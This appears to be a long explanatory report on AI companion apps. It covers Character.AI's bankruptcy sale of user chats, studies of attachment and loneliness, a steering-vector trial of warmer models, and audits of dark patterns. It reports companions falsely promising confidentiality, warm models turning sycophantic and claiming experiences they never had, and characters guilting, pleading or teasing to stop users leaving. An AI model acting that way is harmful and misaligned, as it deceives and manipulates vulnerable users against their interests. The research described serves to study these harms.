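The Garante has since fined Character.AI's operator too, imposing a €158,000 penalty in July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI*. It found problems with the company's privacy notice, age checks and protection of minors, and said the company had been late in assessing the risks to people's data. The company was bankrupt by October 2026.

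### Character.AI's promises and its bankruptcy

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. At least seven families sued the company over suicides or psychological harm that they blamed on its chatbots, and Smalley reports that the lawsuits hastened its financial decline. In 2025, the company stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with characters, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It still had their earlier chats, which were among the assets it could sell to pay its creditors when it filed for bankruptcy.

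Many users had reason to think that nobody would ever sell their conversations. According to the Justice Department filing, the chatbot told people who asked about privacy that it would not share their conversations "without your explicit permission". When two consumer groups tested a character that posed as a therapist, it assured them that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). A language model playing a therapist tends to produce such a line because real therapists say similar things. A user in distress is unlikely to consider that the model has no control over the company's servers.

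The company's written policy was more carefully worded: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). But it let the company transfer personal information if someone bought the business. Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, while actively looking for a buyer. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to disclose whether earlier versions had mentioned such a transfer and how it had told users about the changes.

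The office also asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. By 18 November, the court had appointed a monitor to review the proposed sale of user data, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026).

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder, with a bid of $10 million. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, then disclosed that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the signed contract required a court order letting users' chats move to the buyer without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's statements in the contract about user consent and age checks lapsed once the sale closed, and the buyer did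 not commit to any privacy rules after that date.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). It included chats in which people had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, which the buyer could use to help identify who had written it.

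The attorneys general argued that state law barred the company from selling this information, especially sensitive chats and those users wrote as minors, and that bankruptcy did not release it from its promises. They also objected that the buyer could resell the data. According to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data either. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

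The auction took place in early December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The bid comes to about $1.50 per US account, though it also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

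The company says that adults' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It says that no accounts or associated data of users under 18 will go to the buyer. This meets part of the coalition's minimum demand, but the buyer could still receive some chats that people wrote as children. A user who confided in a character at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account. A 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth would also appear to the company to be an adult, and the Italian regulator had found the company's age checks inadequate only five months earlier. The company did not say in its announcement whether it would delete the minors' data or what else would happen to it.

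Character.AI rejects the description of the deal as "a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs intends to keep running the platform. This is a reasonable reply to people who fear that their chats will end up in a broker's database, and many adults would be upset to lose a character they have talked to for years. But a new operator could have more power to influence users than a broker would. A company that bought Daniel's companion app could reach him through Ruth, while a broker who knew what he had said would have to use an advertisement or an email. There is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs plans to influence users this way, and it says it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards.

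How far it must keep that promise depends partly on the court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects the sale to close around 31 December. Saubestre expected any buyer to inherit the existing privacy policy, though the buyer could offer users incentives to accept a new one. The attorneys general read the November contract as letting the buyer ignore that policy. Saubestre would prefer that users' data be transferred only if they opt in. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of both the chats and the models until it knows how the company built the models, because the company may have trained them on data it had no right to collect or use.

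## How attachment to an AI companion forms

Attachment is an emotional bond that leads people to seek another's company, turn to them for comfort and feel distress when they are apart. Confiding in someone is not enough to show attachment, since people sometimes confide in a stranger on a train. Psychologists first described attachment between infants and their caregivers, and later extended the idea to other relationships, including those with pets. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) adds another sign, the "secure base". For example, a child who knows that a parent is nearby explores the playground more boldly, and an adult with a dependable partner may take more risks at work.

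Several other states can look like attachment in an app's retention figures. Daniel may simply like Ruth, enjoying their chats but soon getting over it if he lost her. He may have a habit of opening the app in bed. Parasocial interest is what a fan feels for a singer who does not know the fan exists. It can deepen into attachment, but Daniel's situation differs because Ruth always answers him. Addiction means continuing to pursue something despite the harm it does, often after the pleasure has gone. Attachment does not imply harm, and most people would be worse off without any.

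### Comfort and care

De Freitas argues that AI companions are "hyper attachment" objects because they combine qualities that people usually find separately. A dog is usually around and never criticises, but it cannot discuss a divorce. A friend can discuss it, but also sleeps, has problems of their own and may say that the divorce was partly Daniel's fault. Ruth, Daniel's AI companion, replies at three in the morning and takes his side. According to attachment theory, people seek an attachment figure when they are distressed, so a companion that answers at the worst moments is well placed to become one.

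De Freitas describes a second route to attachment. People have an impulse to look after anyone who seems distressed or vulnerable, and a companion can seem both. If Ruth says she was lonely all day, Daniel may stay to cheer her up. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need him. Some apps exploit this impulse in the messages they send when a user tries to leave. De Freitas suggests that it could also draw people away from their friends and families, since they would give the AI some of the care they used to give other people.

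*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit post from around 2022 that shows how responsible users can feel for a companion. The writer knew that their Replika was a program, but worried about what would happen to her if they could no longer talk to her, and had avoided her for a day because of it. Other Replika users have described guilt about deleting an account or leaving it idle. Much simpler products can have a similar effect. Children in the 1990s were upset when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died of neglect. An AI companion can go further because it can say what it supposedly needs and respond to the user's excuses.

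The theory fits these reports, but nobody appears to have tested two of its predictions. If De Freitas is right, increasing users' attachment should make a companion's displays of distress better at keeping them in the conversation. Users who feel responsible for their companion should also withdraw more from other people than users who seek just as much comfort from it but don't feel responsible for it. De Freitas considers the evidence for the secure base the weakest part of the account, because few studies compare companions with other kinds of support.

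People do not automatically become attached to an AI companion. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited people at fairs, shopping venues and a museum to chat with a Replika character called Jackie for 15 minutes. Before the chat, participants read that Jackie was either a program without a mind or a companion with thoughts and feelings. Most were unimpressed. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated Jackie's potential to feel in step with them at 2.6 on average, and Jackie's potential to enrich their lives at 3.3. Describing Jackie as having a mind raised the first score somewhat but not the second. These scores reflect first impressions, and a bond takes longer than 15 minutes to form.

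### A month with warmer and colder models

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on how such bonds develop. They wanted to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship while changing as little else as possible, and they used a technique called a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model produces a word. The researchers used thousands of examples that paired a warm, personal reply with a detached one to learn a further list of numbers, the vector. Adding it at a middle layer makes the model's replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder:

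steered numbers = original numbers + (intensity × vector)

They used five intensities: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1, the model showed emotion, talked about itself and claimed experiences it could not have had. At −1, it was formal and impersonal. Written instructions could have produced similar characters, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models that followed a written prompt shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

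The trial enrolled the same 2,028 UK adults as the researchers' survey of AI companionship. Of these, 1,996 started and about nine in ten of those finished. Each person talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or British policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

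| What participants reported | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +6 points |

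People found the warm versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging, so the gap between them narrowed. Over the same month, sadness at the end of the week's conversations, a measure of separation distress, rose by about two points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer models. Participants also felt less understood over time, especially by the warm versions. The early excitement of an ordinary friendship fades too, but friends usually come to understand each other better.

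Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", which researchers also find in addiction. The data also support a milder reading. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model, and people can be sad to lose something they no longer enjoy. But the warm versions left people more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, an effect that a single conversation did not have.

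The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, they announced that the servers would shut down and offered participants a chance to say goodbye for no extra pay. Of those who had talked to the model for a month, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate study where participants had only one session, so politeness alone probably does not explain the result. People who said goodbye also reported much more sadness at parting. On average, the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because surprisingly many people said goodbye to the coldest version.

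Warmth had the strongest effect on engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship at an intensity of 0.5, while full intensity put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer models showed more relationship-seeking behavior. The median model from 2025 corresponded to an intensity of 0.28. Developers may have reached this level without aiming for attachment, because they often train models on people's ratings of short conversations, and warmth is most appealing in a first conversation.

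Besides changing the model's warmth, the vector made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Sycophancy scores rose from 37% to 89% as the intensity increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to agreement. De Freitas would count that as part of the same phenomenon, since validation is one of the features that supposedly make companions so attractive, but the distinction matters to a designer who wants a companion to be friendly without flattering users.

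### How many people the warm versions affected

Averages can hide a minority who respond strongly. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at how each person changed over the month and found that 23% grew sadder at parting while enjoying the AI less. They call this pattern a signal of dependency. To show how much the model's behaviour contributed, they used the "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected than would have been otherwise:

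number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. When the researchers compared people who had personal conversations with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one, it was one more person for every 11, or about 9 points. The reported odds ratios imply that the share with this pattern rose from roughly 21% to 25% in the first comparison and from 18% to 27% in the second.

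"Harm" is a strong word for these results, because the main classification used only the direction of each person's trends. Someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly counted as much as someone with large changes. The results also don't amount to a diagnosis of addiction. However, the participants were members of the general public who were given a model to use for a few minutes a day. People who choose a companion, design its face and talk to it for hours could respond more strongly.

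A month of conversations with the model brought no detectable improvement in psychosocial health. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this effect faded over the weeks. Warmth made no difference to a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing, or to one for loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects, at least over four weeks. People who discussed their personal lives ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But they did about as well as people who had talked to the model only once, so the personal conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct cause of harm.

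The model's memory had no clear effect on most measures. Participants did notice it, rating the model with memory 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33 for the one without. Memory made the model seem slightly more like a friend, but it did not make the model more engaging or people more attached. Even without memory, warm versions seemed more personalised than cold ones. This weakens the assumption that an operator needs a detailed file on a user before the user can grow fond of a companion. However, a month of short chats gives a model little to remember, and a user might be hurt far more if a companion forgot their divorce after two years of conversation.

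### Beliefs that changed without an argument

Talking to the warm versions for a month also changed what people believed about AI in general. They scored 11 points higher than people who had a cold version on whether AI assistants seem conscious, and 5 points higher on whether AI really is conscious and has feelings. Most still thought AI was not conscious. The researchers had not instructed the model to argue for AI consciousness. A month after a single session, they found no significant effect on whether people believed AI was really conscious, so the change seems to require repeated contact.

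This is unintended persuasion, as with Blake Lemoine and LaMDA, though on a much smaller scale. The character's talk about its feelings and its past was evidence, however false, that it had a mind. Participants may have drawn a conclusion from what they heard without coming to trust the character more. We therefore can't infer much from the result about whether a companion could change their minds on other subjects, such as income tax.

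### What Replika's users lost in 2023

Replika's subscribers could once flirt and exchange sexual messages with their characters. In February 2023, after the Italian regulator's order, Luka removed this feature, known as erotic role-play, worldwide and without warning. Characters that had been affectionate the day before now responded to advances with "let's change the subject". Some people who had never paid for the feature also complained that their Replika's personality had changed.

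In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, but many of these were jokes, fond memories or ways around the update's filter. There was no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. In 40 of them, the writer was sad because they felt they had lost their Replika altogether.

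After the Replika software update, posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, still only 0.65% of the total, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. The counts show that some people reacted to the update much as they might to a break-up. They do not show how many of Replika's users suffered, partly because a forum full of upset users attracts other people with complaints.

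Surveys have found strong attachment among committed Replika users. In one, 101 people from Replika forums rated their relationship with their Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, though less so than with a close family member. In another, 120 users imagined losing various things for good. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app or car as by losing their Replika, but they expected to mourn the Replika more. A pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more than their Replika. Both surveys recruited from online communities of enthusiasts, who are probably more attached than the typical user.

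To isolate the effect of a personality change, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. If it left their companion the same, users rated their expected mourning at 8 out of 100. If it made the companion cold towards them, the rating was 51, or 39 if they could restore the old version. In another experiment, users also expected to mourn more after an update that improved their companion by allowing it to be in love with over 600 other people at once. These are predictions about imaginary events, but like the Reddit posts, they suggest that people care about keeping the same character.

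The episode shows how much power a company has over attached users. Luka changed every Replika at once, and no user could keep the old one, whereas a human partner who turns cold affects one person. Luka does not seem to have been trying to exploit anyone's feelings, since the change lost it goodwill and prompted hundreds of posts about refunds. On 24 March, the company let users who had joined before February return to their old companions.

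This reversal also shows that attachment can work against the operator. Users were loyal to their characters and turned on the company that had altered them. An operator that made Ruth suddenly praise a politician might lose Daniel's trust in the same way. It would be more likely to persuade him with changes too small for him to notice, or with a character that had favored the politician from the start.

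Companies could also plan for the end of these relationships. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform has built in a deliberate ending, even though updates, safety measures and closures regularly end them without warning. Knox and colleagues point out that some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left home, which gave the child a happier reason to stop. Companies that charge a monthly subscription have little incentive to build in an ending like that.

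### Companions and loneliness

There is some good evidence that AI companions help people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build from day to day. They propose that it comes mainly from feeling heard, and less from how capably the chatbot handles the conversation.

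De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which a companion app designed for wellness improved students' wellbeing compared with students who did not have it. In another study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. A survey cannot establish what would have happened to them without the app, but if even a few are right, that benefit could offset a great deal of mild dependence.

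UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats. Meeting in person could be one reason people help more, since a fellow student can become a friend and introduce you to others.

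These results can both be right because the studies measured loneliness over different periods. Suppose Daniel rates his loneliness at 7 out of 10 before he talks to Ruth and 5 afterwards, and by the next evening it is back at 7. A study that measures his loneliness before and after each chat would find a large benefit, while one that measures it at the start and end of the month would find none. If he also starts skipping his Thursday football to talk to her, he might be at 8 by the end of the year, even though every conversation made him feel better.

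Longer studies give some support to this darker possibility. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected seemed to lead people to use chatbots, but using chatbots did not seem to make them feel more disconnected. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory.

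In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up intense use, companionship or self-disclosure had slightly lower wellbeing, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The effects were tiny, around 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. For example, someone who has just lost a job may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more.

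Most findings about heavy use leave cause and effect unclear because people choose how much to use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice, for four weeks. Their revised analysis found no significant effects of these conditions. In a draft from March 2025, they reported that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how far to exceed the required five minutes, and those who stayed longer might have ended up lonelier anyway. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

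Averages may also combine people whom companions help with people whom they harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social contacts who look to companions for emotional support. This is discouraging because these are the people app makers most hope to help, but the same pattern would appear if unhappy people seek support. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, found no direct link between session length and loneliness. One group, "fulfilled dependent users", had some of the highest scores for problematic use but were not classed as lonely.

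Taking AI away from people at random makes it easier to tell whether using it causes loneliness or results from it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and others for one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. Among the 442 people who answered the final survey, a difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended.

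Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so AI can apparently replace human contact without users becoming attached to it. The experiment is weaker evidence about people like Daniel, because volunteers had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. A better test would be to take companions away from devoted users for several months, but after what happened to Replika's users in 2023, an ethics committee would have good reason to reject it.

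## Dark patterns in games and in simulated relationships

People attached to a companion usually come back to it on their own. Companies still use tricks to keep them, many of them older than today's chatbots. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, named these tricks "dark patterns" in 2010, although he now calls them deceptive patterns. A familiar one is the subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Psychology of Games' *The State of Dark Patterns in Game Design (Teaser)* (2025) describes the cancellation page of Hulu, a streaming service, where the button that actually cancels is at the bottom and easy to miss.

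### What makes a pattern dark

Rauh and colleagues take their definition from a 2021 paper by Arunesh Mathur, Mihir Kshirsagar and Jonathan Mayer. A dark pattern is an interface that changes people's choices, or the information they get, in a way that helps the designer and leaves the user worse off, whether or not anyone intended this. Hulu's page easily fits this definition because it makes one choice harder to find, and a customer who gives up looking pays for another month.

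In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that dark patterns can be any interaction that nudges users in a direction that puts the company's interests first. Taken literally, that would include a bakery's window display, so the definition also needs to require harm to the user.

Researchers disagree about whether a dark pattern has to be deliberate. Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, reserve the term for deliberate designs and call a bad design that results from inexperience an "anti-pattern". The European Union's Digital Services Act covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". Leaving intent out is practical for outsiders, who can see a design but not why it was approved, and even more so with chatbots, because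 nobody wrote most of their lines.

Early research on dark patterns, which Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) review in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, concentrated on websites. Zagal, Björk and Lewis (2013) listed patterns for games in *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games*. They meant patterns that creators use deliberately, against players' interests and probably without their consent. One is "playing by appointment", where the game sets when people have to play. Suppose Maya's football game lets her grow a better pitch overnight, but the grass dies unless she waters it by eight in the morning. She has to open the game by then even if she doesn't feel like it. Another is "pay to skip", where the publisher sells a way around part of its own game, such as by charging Maya 99 cents to make the grass grow at once.

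Other patterns use friendships. In a "social pyramid scheme", players need to recruit friends to get certain rewards, and the friends then need recruits of their own. Gray (2014) lists FarmVille as an example because players could not reach some of its goals unless their friends played too. Maya's friends might join such a game to avoid letting her down, and she might then keep playing because she doesn't want to disappoint them. A companion app can create similar pressure without involving friends, since the user may not want to let the character down.

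Some of these patterns are now standard in free games. Chen, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *The Prevalence and Co-occurrences of Dark Patterns*, recorded an hour of play in each of the 50 top-earning free games on the US Google Play store. Playing by appointment, in-game currencies, purchases that players use up and "psychological manipulation" each appeared in over 80% of the games. The average game had more than six instances of psychological manipulation, a broad category that includes false countdowns but also rewards for completing a collection, which children's sticker albums have long offered. Games with more psychological manipulation also had more ways to spend money, perhaps partly because bigger games have more of both.

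Deterding, Stenros and Montola (2020), in *Against “Dark Game Design Patterns”*, object to the whole approach. They point out that Zagal and colleagues say whether a pattern is dark depends on what the creator intended and what the player wanted, but then call features such as "grinding", the repetition of dull tasks to make progress, dark in themselves. They also suspect prejudice against the casual free games that were new at the time. Older role-playing games also made people fight the same monsters for hours, and many players loved them. This is a good reason not to judge a game by counting its features. Deterding and his co-authors still see value in asking whether a design is transparent and whether players regret the time or money they spent, and these questions help with the harder cases.

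### Daily rewards, difficult levels and thank-you messages

Replika gives users coins for their first visit of the day. This affects users' choices and benefits the company, but it is not obvious that users lose anything, and someone who would have opened the app anyway gets free coins. It would be different if missing one day wiped out a month's progress, because people would then log in to avoid a loss the company had created. One way to check whether the daily reward burdens users is to offer the same coins as a weekly lump sum. If most users preferred the lump sum, the daily visits were a burden they accepted to get the coins.

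A difficult level takes up players' time and frustrates them, but many people play games for exactly that. The difficulty becomes questionable when the publisher sells a way past the level, since it then earns money from the frustration. An identical level could appear in a game that doesn't sell a skip, so nobody can tell from the level alone whether the publisher made it worse in order to sell one. The evidence would be in the publisher's own randomised tests. If it tried two versions and kept the one that players enjoyed less because that version sold more skips, the level would be a dark pattern.

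Suppose Daniel buys his companion Ruth a $5 hat in the app's shop, and she says she loves it. In the fiction, she is politely thanking him for a present, but a company has actually sold him a picture of a hat, and her thanks may encourage him to buy another. If she is just as pleased with a poem, which costs him nothing, her thanks don't push him towards the shop. If she is affectionate only after a purchase, the company is using her affection to reward spending.

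An auditor who sees only the screen can't settle cases like these, which limits what even a careful audit of companion apps can establish.

### An audit of five companion apps

Rauh and colleagues chose five apps from a list of over 130, taking those with the most users among the apps that focus on relationships and let users customise a character. On each app, one researcher followed a three-stage script. They signed up and created a character, then explored everything they could without paying, and finally bought some currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. They also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see which notifications arrived. Two researchers separately reviewed each recording of the second and third stages, marked what they found and then compared notes.

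They found 87 dark patterns involving information, 100 involving choices and 89 that fitted neither category.

| App | Information | Choices | Other | Relationship has levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | Yes |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | No |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | Yes |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | No |

Most of the information problems were missing or unclear details, often about what a subscription included or how to end it. Some claims were exaggerated, such as a character's "infinite" memory. Over half of the choice patterns presented the options unequally, typically with a large button to subscribe and a tiny "X" to refuse. Paradot told the researcher that it was creating memories of their conversations, then showed a sales pitch when the researcher tried to view those memories. Linky gives out its daily coins on the subscription screen,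 so users see the offer whenever they collect them.

These tricks would work in any app, but others depend on the character. Linky, Paradot and Replika give the user's relationship with the character a level, like a wizard's level in a fantasy game. Users raise it through certain actions, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Unlike the wizard's level, which records what the player has done in the game, a relationship level is supposed to show how close two individuals are, and the company decides what counts as getting closer.

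Linky also has gacha draws, named after Japanese vending machines that sell toys in capsules. Users spend in-app currency on a random card and hope for a rare one. Rauh and colleagues call this an explicit gambling mechanism. Linky's game centre has slot machines as well.

Near the end, the researchers told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's sent a slightly reproachful message and walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of its own blank face. These are single replies from each app, so they show that such replies happen but not how often.

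The counts can't be used to rank the apps, because an app with more features has more screens to criticise, and a tiny "X" counts as much as a false claim about what the user is buying. The recordings cover a new user's first experience in November 2025, so they cannot show how a character behaves after a year or whether any of these screens changed users' behaviour.

After discussion, the researchers still disagreed about 4 of the information patterns, 8 of the choice patterns and 11 of the others. They mostly disagreed about degree, for example when an ordinary advertisement inside an app becomes manipulative. The disagreements were few, but the researchers had developed the method together, and another team might set different thresholds.

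Rauh and colleagues also searched almost 14,000 Google Play reviews for similar complaints. Some users had paid and not received what they expected, but bugs and poor performance annoyed them more. Users mentioned enjoying human-like behaviour more often than disliking it, so a company that removed it to protect them would also remove part of the app's appeal.

### What happens when users say goodbye

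Some people say goodbye before closing an app, as they would to a person, and this lets the operator detect when it is about to lose their attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing companion. The share rose above half among the longest conversations.

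To see how the apps respond when a user leaves, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative. PolyBuzz's characters replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.AI's 27% and Chai's 14%. Flourish's never did. The study's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

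The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of the five tactics, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, other people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

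| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Time spent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss ("one more thing") | 16% | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm or forbids them to go | 13% | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
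| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The most common tactic, a reply like "Leaving already?", is also the mildest. Hosts often say this to guests, and few people would call that manipulation. Even excluding replies that used only this tactic, about a quarter of goodbyes on the five apps received a manipulative answer.

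People stayed longest after a hint that there was "one more thing" to say, and the study's claim that manipulation increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times comes from this hint. The ratio is large because hardly anyone wrote back after a neutral farewell. The hint added about three messages and 80 seconds. That is trivial for one person, but if the hint worked as well outside the laboratory, a million such goodbyes would add about 22,000 hours of use.

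Part of the effect may not come from manipulation. The neutral farewell ended the conversation, while the other replies gave people something to respond to. A friendly question such as "Will you be back tomorrow?" might also have kept them for a while, but the researchers did not test one. Participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may have been easier to delay than people who had to leave.

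### Curiosity, anger and good manners

The researchers asked how curious, angry or guilty people had felt after Jessie's reply, and whether they had expected to enjoy carrying on, because it would be hard to say that the tactics harmed people who stayed for enjoyment. They then checked whether each tactic had increased any of these feelings and whether people who felt them more strongly had stayed longer.

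Curiosity helped to explain why the hint worked. Anger led people to write more, but not to stay longer, probably because they sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In the second experiment, after a 15-minute chat, people who got the hint rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 after a neutral farewell. People expected to enjoy continuing about equally in both cases. The hint seems to have worked like a television cliffhanger, which can keep people watching a series they no longer like much.

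This evidence about why the tactics worked is weaker than the evidence that they worked. The researchers assigned Jessie's replies at random, but they couldn't do the same with participants' feelings, which they asked about only after the conversation.

The conversations suggest that people also stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, while only 15% reacted negatively. When Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". The questionnaire did not measure politeness, so nobody knows how much of the extra time it explains, but it could easily matter more than anger.

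These people had known Jessie for 15 minutes, so the tactics can work without attachment. In the second experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. This is weak evidence about Daniel and Ruth, because ten more minutes do not create a bond, and curiosity may not depend on one anyway. Guilt probably does depend on a bond, so an experiment with people who had used a companion for months might find that "I need you" works much better on them than it did on strangers.

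### What the tactics cost the company

The last experiment, with 1,137 people, suggests that some of these tactics could damage a business. People who read that a companion had grabbed the user's arm or told the user it needed them were much more willing to stop using the app and to warn others about it. They were also more inclined to say that the company deserved to be sued, though their average rating for this was still below 40 out of 100. After the first experiment, participants complained unprompted on Reddit. They called Jessie "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

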